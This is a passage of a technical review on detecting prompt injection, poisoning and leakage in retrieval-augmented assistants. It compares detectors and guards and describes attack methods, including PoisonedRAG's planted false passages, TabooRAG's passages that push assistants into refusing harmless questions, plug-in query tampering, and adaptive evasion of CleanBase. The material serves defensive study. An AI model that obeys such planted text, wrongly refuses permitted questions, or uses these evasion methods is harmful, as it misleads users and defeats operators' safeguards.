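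Zhang and colleagues also tried instructing the assistant to ignore or refuse injected requests. They report that this sharply reduced answer quality, which is true for general questions. On questions that need several facts, however, ROUGE-L was 0.465 with the instruction and 0.474 with KFS-RAG, and the assistant leaked less with the instruction by all five measures. KFS-RAG adds about 0.6 seconds to a six-second response. It still reduced leakage when the researchers planted commands in the documents, but they tested only single questions, not conversations.

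### What a permitted user or document can still do

Defenders of detection can reply that access rules have no effect when the user is allowed to read the document. A permission filter won't stop a technician who can read the whole service manual from copying it for a competitor. Nor will it block a ticket note that contains a hostile command if the note is open to all staff. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) makes the same point about planted instructions and concludes that checking a user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough.

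In the table below, the entries for filtering and flow control follow from the rules of those methods, assuming the labels are correct. The entries for rewriting are based on how PARSE and KFS-RAG work and on tests of both.

| Attack | Filtering before the search | Flow control | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for another role's records | Stops it | Stops it if the system checks answers as well as actions | Reveals less text |
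| Membership inference on a forbidden document | Stops it | May fail, because a blocked answer can reveal that the document exists | Untested |
| Bulk extraction by a permitted user | No effect | No effect | Less copying, but facts still come out |
| Planted command to send data out | No effect on permitted documents | Stops it if every outgoing channel has a check | May succeed less often |
| Planted command to change an answer | No effect on permitted documents | Stops it only if untrusted text can't influence answers | May succeed less often |
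| False statement | No effect on permitted documents | As above | Likely to survive as a fact |

Preventing verbatim copying doesn't stop a permitted user from extracting facts. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any sequence of eight words matching a protected document, and copying of longer passages fell to zero. But an attacker who adapted each question to the previous reply still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts in three queries to the model Qwen3-8B, up from 3.3% after one. KFS-RAG might be open to the same attack, since each reply is supposed to contain a relevant fact. An operator could slow such an attacker by limiting how many questions each user can ask.

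Few researchers have studied this attacker. Of the 118 studies in the survey, 16 considered an authorised user, and 11 let the attacker adapt over several queries.

Access rules can do more against false statements if they restrict which documents the system can use for an answer, as well as who can read it. The pump maker could have the system use only approved manuals for questions about pressure limits, so the customer's ticket note would not affect those answers. But technicians would lose engineers' notes about faults that the manuals don't cover, and a false figure in an approved manual would still reach them.

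## Whether more context helps a detector or misleads it

Access rules don't stop the customer's ticket note, so an operator still needs a detector and has to decide how much of the deployment context to give it. Rai's detector, nokast-secureRAG, reads both the query and the retrieved text, because an instruction can be appropriate for one query but not another. But She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) found in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* that adding harmless documents to a guard's input often changed correct verdicts to wrong ones.

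### Hiding the query or the passage

Rai reran the detector on the same 659 test records to see which part of the input it was using. One run hid the query, one hid the passage, and one paired each passage with a query from another record. The last column is calculated from the rates.

| Input | Recall, % | False-positive rate, % | Harmless records flagged, of 342 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query and passage | 99.4 | 2.6 | 9 |
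| Passage only | 98.7 | 3.8 | 13 |
| Query only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passage with an unrelated query | 99.0 | 8.5 | 29 |

With the passage hidden, the detector labelled everything safe, as expected, since every attack in the data is in the passage. Hiding the query led to about two more missed attacks and four more false alarms. Rai concludes that the query measurably reduces false positives, but a difference of four records is weak evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the original false-positive rate runs from 1.4% to 4.9%, which includes the 3.8% rate measured with the query hidden. The detector had also not been trained with empty queries, so some of the extra alarms may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing information. A fairer comparison would use a second detector trained on passages alone.

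The unrelated queries had a clearer effect, tripling the number of false alarms. This shows that the detector does use the query, but a wrong query was worse than none. That matters to the pump maker because a search often returns passages that have little to do with the question, like the engineer's complaint about a late reimbursement. The effect would probably be smaller in the pump maker's system than with queries from random records, because retrieved passages at least resemble the query.

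However, some of those 29 alarms may be correct, because Rai kept each passage's original label after exchanging the queries, and a new query can change the right label. The exchange test treats malice as a property of the passage alone, whereas in the flip pairs it also depends on the passage's surroundings.

### A test that would isolate the query

Flip pairs don't isolate the effect of the query, because the passage around the shared sentence changes too. For example, a command to delete previous output looks normal in a disk-utility manual but out of place in a news item, whatever the user asked.

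To isolate the effect of the query, a test has to keep the whole passage fixed. Chang and colleagues give the example of a sentence about sending a completed report. The same document containing that sentence can be paired with a request to carry out its instructions and with a request to summarise it. A detector that reads only the passage gives both cases the same verdict, so it can't get both right.

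Such a pair has a loophole, since a detector could ignore the document and learn that requests to carry out instructions are always safe. Crossing two queries with two passages closes it. Suppose the pump maker has two copies of a handover note that differ in one instruction:

| Query | Note says to send the checklist to an address | Note says to delete stored readings |
|---|---|---|
| "Submit the checklist as the note describes" | The assistant may follow it | The assistant should not follow it |
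| "Reset the controller as the note describes" | The assistant should not follow it | The assistant may follow it |

A detector that reads only the note gets exactly two of the four cases right, and so does one that reads only the query. Scoring the two separately and adding the scores doesn't help either. Let a₁ and a₂ be the scores of the queries, b₁ and b₂ those of the notes, and t the threshold above which the detector flags a case. To get all four right, it would need

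a₁ + b₁ ≤ t and a₂ + b₂ ≤ t, but a₁ + b₂ > t and a₂ + b₁ > t.

Adding the first two conditions gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ ≤ 2t, but adding the last two gives a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂ > 2t. This is a contradiction, so only a detector that relates the instruction to the query can pass.

The same design works for other parts of the context. Chang and colleagues describe an email that asks for details of a company's planned share sale, which may be a legitimate request if it comes from a colleague but an injection if it comes from an outsider. A test could keep the email and the query fixed and change only the sender.

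*AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this than most benchmarks. It labels an input by its relation to a higher-priority instruction, such as the system prompt above a user's message, or the user's request above a tool's output. An aligned instruction supports the higher-priority one, as when a grammar checker tells a writing assistant to use the active voice. A misaligned instruction is an attempt to override it. Inputs that do neither form a third category.

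Their detector classifies the input using the model's attention, meaning how strongly the model connects each token of the input with each token of the higher instruction. Its false-positive and miss rates, averaged over eight fields, were 5% or less with all three language models. Prompt Guard 2, a text-only detector, missed 95% to 100% of the misaligned user messages and 70% to 100% of the misaligned tool outputs. These miss rates are high, but a message that only contradicts a rule in the system prompt may contain none of the wording that Prompt Guard 2 looks for.

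The benchmark still doesn't isolate the effect of context, because Jia and colleagues vary the text of the input along with its label. An earlier classifier, which they retrained on their own data, missed at most 17% of misaligned tool outputs in any field and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the others. If that classifier reads only the tool output, as their description suggests, it could recognise most of these attacks without seeing the user's request.

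### Irrelevant patterns in the added context

A longer input also contains more patterns that happen to occur alongside attacks in the training data. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) studied this with probes on six open models carrying out AgentDojo's simulated tasks. In the usual test, the attack cases are moments when the model has just read injected text, and the harmless cases are other moments in the same conversations. The attack and harmless cases therefore also differ in when they occur and how much the model has just read.

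A simple classifier given seven numbers about position and length, but none of the text, reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had trained on. The probes reached 0.97 to 1.00, so a near-perfect score in this test is weak evidence that a probe has learned to detect injections.

Kale and Vishwanath then built two kinds of harmless case to match each attack. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the injection. A look-alike has the attack's formatting but contains a harmless notice. They trained the same kind of classifier with and without these cases. The table gives the median percentage flagged at the default threshold, for applications seen in training.

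| Test case | Usual training data | Matched cases added |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | 59 | 17 |
| Harmless look-alike | 95 | 11 |
| Harmless instruction to a human reader | 81 | 33 |
| Attack in plain text, without the formatting | 97 | 96 |

The added training data removed most of the false alarms and hardly affected detection of the plain-text attacks. A third of harmless instructions still set off an alarm, which would be a heavy burden for a company whose database is full of manuals. The improvement came from the choice of examples, and the same examples helped a text-only filter, so part of the advantage that studies attribute to context may come from better training data.

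*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar problem in an agent that works with images and text. Four numbers, including the step in the task and the length of the prompt, separated attacks from harmless cases. When the harmless cases contained inserted text of about the same length, the probes ranked that text as more suspicious than the real injection in 70% of runs for one type of input and 85% for another.

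Document length can cause errors even if the detector has learned to recognize malicious prompts. DeFuse, the email detector described earlier, splits a document into windows and uses the highest score, so each extra window is another chance of a false alarm. In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold rises with length, while recall stays close to 1 and the AUROC is still 0.9978 at 2,000 words. An operator can correct this by setting the threshold on documents of the length it uses, but that won't fix a detector that has learned to react to position.

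### Harmless documents that change a guard's verdict

She et al. tested five language models as guards against harmful content: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20B and gpt-oss-120B. They collected 6,795 harmful queries from seven benchmarks. For each query, they retrieved five passages from English Wikipedia by keyword search and combined them with the query using a standard template.

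An input guard g judged each query x twice, once alone and once in its longer form x_RAG. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed:

flip rate = (number of queries with g(x) ≠ g(x_RAG)) / (number of queries).

For output guards, the researchers took 54,179 answers from eight language models and compared the verdicts on the same answer with and without the documents in the query. The flip rate, the share of verdicts that changed, can be computed without labels, but it also counts changes from a wrong verdict to a right one. To determine which verdicts were right, the researchers used the benchmarks' labels for input guards. For output guards, they labelled samples of flips by hand, 150 for harmful queries and 50 for safe ones.

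| Guard and queries | Average flip rate, % | Flips from right to wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Input guard, harmful queries | 10.9 | 72 |
| Output guard, harmful queries | 8.4 | 64 |
| Input guard, safe queries | about 14 | 33 |
| Output guard, safe queries | – | 62 |

The averages combine very different results for individual models. Input flip rates for harmful queries ranged from 3% to 24%, with Llama Guard 4 the highest. About 90% of its flips were from right to wrong, so it passed roughly 22% of all harmful queries with the documents after correctly blocking them without the documents. As an output guard, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama models. Llama Guard 3 improved on balance in a sample of 30 of its output flips for harmful queries, with only a third for the worse.

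The 1,569 safe queries came from two benchmarks of innocent requests that guards tend to block. On these queries, the documents corrected the input guards' verdicts more often than they introduced errors. She et al. infer that harmless encyclopaedia text pushes input guards towards the verdict "safe", so they miss harmful requests but also raise fewer false alarms. The hand-labelled output flips don't show this reversal, although 50 cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion from.

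A push towards "safe" has the same effect as raising a detector's threshold, and an operator could partly undo it by setting the threshold on inputs that include documents. But if the documents pushed every query equally towards "safe", every flip on a harmful query would be an error, and 28% of those flips were corrections. The documents must therefore also change how a guard ranks queries by suspicion, which a new threshold can't fix. The study reports verdicts, not scores, so it can't show how much each effect contributes.

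A single document caused most of the flips, and increasing the number to ten added few more for most guards. Passages chosen at random lowered the input flip rate for three guards and raised it for the other two. A retriever that searches by meaning gave lower rates than the keyword search, but many flips remained. The researchers conclude that neither the number of documents nor their relevance is the main cause. The template may be part of the cause, because it adds an instruction to answer from the documents and the model's own knowledge. The researchers report no test of the template without documents, which would have settled whether it is.

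Two general remedies were also tested, more reasoning and revised prompts. More reasoning lowered the flip rate of gpt-oss-120B by about 0.5 percentage points as an input guard and 1.5 points as an output guard. The smaller gpt-oss model used up its token limit before reaching a verdict in about 20% of cases. Revised prompts that told the guards to ignore retrieved passages lowered the flip rate for three of the five input guards and all the output guards. However, for four of the input guards, a larger share of the remaining flips were errors.

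### What each result implies for a detector's design

She and colleagues test whether a guard recognises harmful content. A request for help with making a bomb is just as harmful next to an article about mining, so they require the guard to give the same verdict for any set of harmless documents D:

g(x, D) = g(x).

Injection detection, by contrast, sometimes requires the verdict to change with the context. In the crossed test above, a detector that gave each note the same verdict whatever the query would be perfectly consistent but wrong in half the cases. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they involve different tasks. Rai changes the query beside a suspect passage, and a changed verdict is sometimes correct. She and colleagues add passages beside a suspect query, and a changed verdict is always an inconsistency.

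The guards' flips occurred when they received the query and the documents together, yet Rai cites these errors as a reason to build a detector that considers both together. For harmful content, the results support leaving the documents out. If the right verdict doesn't depend on the documents, they give the guard no information it needs and may distract it. An operator can check the query before the application attaches any passages, and later check the answer alongside the original query. This makes the flip rate zero by construction, which no revised prompt achieved.

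An exception to this rule is a request to explain the second step of a retrieved procedure, which may be harmful or harmless depending on the procedure. A query guard without the documents can't distinguish the two cases, so the operator has to rely on the output guard, which can classify the explanation itself.

An injection detector needs the query, but supplying it is not enough. The training data must also contain cases in which the query changes the answer. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*, describe a detector, CAD, that judges each sentence sⱼ of a document s retrieved for a query q. If φ turns text into an embedding, CAD represents the sentence by two lists of numbers joined together:

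φ(sⱼ) and φ(q, s) − φ(q, s without sⱼ).

The second list measures how much the sentence changes the overall meaning of the query and document. A sentence that fits its surroundings should change that meaning little. To make training data, the developers paired every query generated for a document with every injected version of that document and labelled the inserted sentences malicious. A sentence's label never changes with the query, so CAD can't learn from this data that an instruction is acceptable for one request but not for another. The query may still help it detect off-topic sentences.

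Rai's training data have a similar gap, because all the flip pairs are in the test set. That may be why hiding the query made so little difference. The pump maker could fill the gap with crossed cases from its own manuals and tickets, and add clean twins and look-alikes to remove accidental patterns.

Comparing an input with the user's task may also help a detector find the injections that the model will follow. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) compared five detection methods that use a model's internal state, with the same 1,000 harmless prompts as controls. Attention Tracker measures whether the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. On a Qwen model, its AUROC was 0.949 for injections that the model followed and 0.691 for those that it didn't. PIShield, which is trained to recognise the presence of an injection, scored 0.637 for the injections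 that the model followed and 0.898 for the others. The ordering was the same on a Gemma model. The test prompts clearly separated the task from the outside text, which an ordinary RAG prompt may not do.

Other parts of the deployment context don't have to be in the detector's input. The application's purpose is the same for every request, so an operator can build it into the training data, as Kholkar and Ahuja did with CaptureGuard. A fixed rule can check the user's permissions before the search. The query is the most important part to include in the input, because it changes with every request and no simple rule can interpret it.

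The system's response to a flagged passage should also depend on what the verdict means. In the crossed test, an honest engineer may have written both notes, and an instruction the user didn't ask for doesn't prove malice. The system could therefore keep the flagged note as a source of facts and stop the assistant from following its instruction, instead of deleting the note from the database.

Checking each retrieved passage separately with the query prevents harmless passages from affecting how the detector classifies a hostile one. But Chang and colleagues describe an attack split across two web pages. The first contains instructions for a coding assistant to serve its files on a local web server and visit the second, which contains instructions to open that server to the internet. A detector that checks each page alone may not find enough in either to raise an alarm, so an operator worried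 about such attacks would also need to check the passages together.

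## Whether the gains hold against unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

In its main test, nokast-secureRAG missed only two of 311 attacks, but all 311 came from the same generator as its training examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well it detects other kinds of attack. Text-only detectors often do much worse on unfamiliar datasets, and giving a detector the query as well may not prevent this. An attacker can also study a detector and write text that evades it.

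### Fluent false passages

In PoisonedRAG, the attacker chooses a question and a false answer to it. A language model writes passages that support the false answer, and the attacker plants them in the database. Each passage P joins two pieces of text:

P = S + I.

In each planted passage, the text S makes the search return the passage, and the text I leads the assistant to the false answer. An attacker who can't examine the retriever uses the target question as S. The usual attack plants five passages per question, which can displace all the genuine ones in a system that retrieves five. In *PIDP-Attack*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran PoisonedRAG against eight language models on three public collections. The models gave the false answer to between 77% and 100% of the questions, depending on the model and collection.

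Rai tested nokast-secureRAG on 300 of these passages, each paired with its target question. A typical passage states as fact the wrong number of episodes for a season of a television programme. The detector flagged 2, a recall of 0.7%. The same model had flagged 43 (14.3%) before fine-tuning, and the pattern rules flagged none.

Rai sees this as a limit of the detector's scope rather than a failure to generalise. The detector checks whether an instruction in the passage conflicts with the user's query. This passage contains no instruction, and its episode count is false whatever the user asks. An operator worried about false facts would therefore need to check for those separately.

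This explains why recall is low, but not why it fell from 43 passages to 2 after fine-tuning. If the attack were merely out of scope, fine-tuning should have made little difference. The drop is far too large to be chance, so training must have changed how the model treats such text. Rai accepts this and suggests that fine-tuning focused the model on injected instructions and weakened its vaguer suspicion of unusual text.

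The test contained no honest passages, so it is unclear whether the untuned model's higher flag rate reflected any ability to detect false ones. That model was already a poor detector, missing most attacks in the main test. If it would also flag about 14% of honest passages from the same three collections, fine-tuning did not remove any useful detection. Running both versions on such passages would settle the question. The fine-tuned detector flagged 0.7% of the false passages, which is lower than its 2.6% false-positive rate in the main test, so there is no sign that it can tell false passages from honest ones.

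If a detector misses attacks because they fall outside its scope, the operator needs a second detector. If training also narrows the range of attacks it catches, the operator should retest it after each round of training on every kind of attack, including kinds that the new examples don't cover.

Giving the detector more information about the query wouldn't help here, because a false answer fits the question as well as a true one. The useful context is in the other retrieved passages or the rest of the database. CleanBase, which looks for near-copies in the database, caught most of the planted passages when the attacker had no access to the retriever.

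### Passages that make the system refuse

A planted passage can also stop the assistant from answering. In the ConfusedPilot tests, marking a document confidential had this effect on Copilot. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, TabooRAG, that causes refusals without giving the assistant any instruction. The planted passage presents the subject of a harmless question as dangerous, discriminatory or legally restricted. In one example, an invented court order restricts disclosing someone's identity. The assistant reads the passage alongside the question and refuses because of its safety training.

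The attacker develops each passage on a separate RAG system, then plants it in the target's database without querying the target. This works because different companies train their models to refuse for similar reasons. Passages developed against Llama 3 8B, for example, made GPT-5.2 refuse 83.3% of the questions in one collection.

The main test used nine language models and 200 questions from each of three public collections. An attack succeeded if the system refused a question, or said it didn't know, after answering the same question without the attack. Li and colleagues compared TabooRAG with five other attacks, adapting two of them to cause refusals instead of false answers. They then repeated the test with Prompt Guard 1 checking every document before it entered the database. The table gives average success rates over the 27 combinations of model and collection, some of them calculated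 from the individual results.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | Success without a filter, % | Success with Prompt Guard 1, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| WDoS | A safety warning with an instruction to refuse | 50.1 | 3.2 |
| Jamming | Odd text found by repeated trials | 30.4 | 7.2 |
| MutedRAG | An instruction to do something harmful | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| PoisonedRAG, adapted | Five passages that support a refusal | 41.8 | 25.2 |
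| AuthChain, adapted | One passage with invented evidence and authority | 41.0 | 35.2 |
| TabooRAG | One passage about an invented risk | 66.2 | 62.1 |

Prompt Guard prevented 94% of the WDoS attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but only about 6% of the TabooRAG attacks, so an operator who tested it only on WDoS would overestimate how well it works against other attacks. These percentages differ from recall because an attack can also fail if the search doesn't return the passage or if the model answers anyway. But the filter either blocks a planted document or leaves it unchanged, so it probably blocked only about 6% of the TabooRAG passages that would have worked.

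Newer text-only detectors are better than Prompt Guard 1 at finding planted instructions, but TabooRAG has none to find.

A further test, with GPT-5.2 as the assistant, included a filter that does use the query. A language model scored each retrieved passage from 0 to 1 for relevance to the query, and the system discarded those below 0.5. In the same test, Prompt Guard 1 checked every retrieved passage, not only new documents. The table gives TabooRAG's success rate in percent.

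| Defence | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |
| Prompt Guard 1 on each passage | 76.9 | 71.2 | 83.1 |
| Relevance to the query | 71.3 | 66.7 | 78.5 |
| Rewording the query before the search | 74.1 | 43.8 | 95.4 |
| Plausibility check on new documents | 75.0 | 64.7 | 92.3 |
| Fake-news classifier on new documents | 53.7 | 67.3 | 76.9 |

With Prompt Guard, the attack succeeded slightly more often on two of the three collections. The increases are small enough to be chance, since success rates typically varied by about two percentage points between runs. But Li and colleagues explain that a filter can help the attack by wrongly removing legitimate passages while leaving the malicious one, so the assistant has less evidence against the invented risk.

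The relevance filter did better than Prompt Guard on all three collections, but most attacks still succeeded. The filter is weak because any malicious passage that reaches it has already passed two other tests of relevance. The attacker opens each draft with a paraphrase of the question and rejects any draft that doesn't rank among the top three results in the practice system. The target's own search then returns only the k passages that score highest for the query.

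The filter can therefore remove a hostile passage only when its relevance judgement differs from the search engine's. A ticket note claiming that a valve's pressure limit is under a legal restriction is relevant to questions about that valve, even if the claim is false. To recognise the attack, a detector would have to check whether the restriction exists, perhaps by looking up who wrote the note or searching official documents for it.

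The fake-news classifier, which doesn't use the query, reduced attack success more than the relevance filter did on Natural Questions and slightly more on HotpotQA. The comparison is uneven because the classifier checked only new documents, but it doesn't support the idea that adding the query generally improves a filter. The plausibility check relied on superficial signs of truth. In a test on Natural Questions, it passed 96.3% of TabooRAG passages but only 14.8% of versions without invented details such as named files and events.

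The attacker in these tests knows the question in advance, whereas the pump maker's customer can only guess what a technician will ask. But rewording the query hardly reduced the attack's success on two of the collections, so knowing roughly what people ask may be enough for an attack to work.

Finding the right manual page may not protect the technician either. When the researchers added every passage known to contain the answer, TabooRAG still succeeded 77.8% of the time on Natural Questions with GPT-5.2. The success rate of the adapted PoisonedRAG attack fell from 42.8% to 3.7%, which suggests that this attack works largely by keeping genuine passages out of the prompt.

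### Attacks on the query and the database together

Rai's detector assumes that the user's query is honest, and many query filters assume that the documents are. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues described an attack that breaks both assumptions. The attacker adds a fixed piece of text δ to every user's query q, for instance through a compromised plug-in or gateway, so the system receives

q′ = q + δ.

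The added text contains a question chosen by the attacker and instructs the model to answer it. It also steers the search towards passages the attacker has planted, which give a false answer to that question. A technician who asks about travel claims could therefore receive a false answer about something else. Unlike in PoisonedRAG, the attacker doesn't need to know what users will ask.

The combined attack succeeded 98.1% of the time on average, compared with 92.0% for PoisonedRAG. The difference is hard to interpret because PoisonedRAG had a separate target for each query, while the combined attack had one fixed target for each of the three collections. The combined attack also requires control over other people's queries, which the pump maker's customer doesn't have.

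Wang and colleagues did not test any detectors against the attack. They omitted extra safeguards to measure the risk without them, and they left filtering and query rewriting to future work. They suggest that operators monitor queries for unusual endings, record where new passages come from, and look for retrieved instructions unrelated to the user's query.

A simple query filter might well catch the published attack, because the added text includes the kind of override command that pattern rules look for. A subtler version would be harder to catch for a detector that compares passages with the query. The attacker has written the passages and part of the query, so the two match. The detector would need the user's original query, which the operator may never receive if a plug-in on the user's computer has altered it.

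CleanBase might also catch the published form of the attack, since all five planted passages begin with the same question and probably resemble one another. But two planted passages would escape it, and in a smaller test with Llama and Qwen models, two were enough for a success rate above 95% on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On these two collections, an attacker who also controls the query can therefore plant fewer documents to evade CleanBase with almost no loss of success. MS MARCO was harder, with about 30% success from one passage and over 90% from five.

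### Attackers who know the defence

An attack is adaptive if the attacker designs it to defeat a particular defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr and colleagues tested published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection and found that adaptive attacks defeated most of them, including many whose original papers had reported strong results.

Adaptive tests have been published for at least three of the context-aware detectors described above: CleanBase, LeakGauge and CanaryRAG. Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase against two attackers who made the planted documents less alike. The first knew the method but not its settings, and had a language model reword the documents to be as different as possible while keeping their meaning. The second had full knowledge and used the detector's own embedding model to keep each document close to the question but far from the others. The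 table gives averages over six collections, in percent.

| Version of PoisonedRAG | Documents CleanBase missed | Success without CleanBase | Success with CleanBase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box, original | 5.7 | 52.7 | 8.3 |
| Black-box, reworded | 20.3 | 46.8 | 20.0 |
| White-box, original | 34.2 | 58.3 | 29.5 |
| White-box, made to differ | 96.1 | 38.7 | 37.3 |

Comparisons between the two white-box versions are approximate, because another run of the original attack succeeded only 48.8% of the time without CleanBase.

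Adapting makes the attack less successful when there is no defence, but someone attacking a database that CleanBase protects would look at the last column, where it more than doubles the success of the black-box attack and also helps the white-box one. Such an attacker will use whichever available attack works best, so the remaining risk is

max over a in A of success(a),

where A is the set of attacks the attacker can carry out and success(a) is the success rate of attack a with the defence in place.

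By this measure, CleanBase lowers the risk from 58.3% to 37.3% against a white-box attacker, a useful reduction but much smaller than its results on most other attacks suggest. The 20.0% figure for a black-box attacker probably underestimates the risk, because rewording isn't always the attacker's best option. On the finance collection, planting five reworded documents succeeded 19% of the time, while planting only two ordinary ones succeeded 29% of the time. Results also vary widely between collections, with reworded documents succeeding 52% of the time on Natural Questions but 12% on a collection of scientific claims.

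LeakGauge missed most leaks when the attacker could examine both the model and the detector, but caught nearly all of them when it used a second test sentence unknown to the attacker. CanaryRAG remained effective against queries meant to suppress or disguise its random strings, though a search for wording that defeats both of its paths at once would be a harder test.

An operator can therefore gain some protection from a secret that is easy to change, such as LeakGauge's extra sentence. The embedding model in CleanBase is less suitable as a secret, because changing it can greatly reduce recall even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

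Rai reports no adaptive tests of nokast-secureRAG. The untested attacks include wording optimised against the model, instructions split across several passages, injections optimised for retrieval, and attempts by human testers. The test set also has only six records labelled "suspicious", which covers instructions that are out of place but not clearly malicious. The detector labelled one of them correctly and four as malicious. Labelling suspicious text as malicious is a cautious error, but six records are too few to show how the detector would perform if attackers wrote mostly in this style.

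The model's weights are public, so an attacker can test drafts of an attack on an exact copy. If each draft were as likely to pass as the attacks in the main test, an attacker would need about 156 drafts on average to find one that passes. Checking that many in batches, at 37 milliseconds per draft, would take less than six seconds.

This is only a rough estimate, because similar drafts tend to pass or fail together, and a draft that passes must still be retrieved and mislead the assistant. But the attacker can check the drafts offline without alerting the pump maker. The pump maker could fine-tune the detector on its own tickets and keep the new version private, although drafts that pass the public model might still pass the private one.
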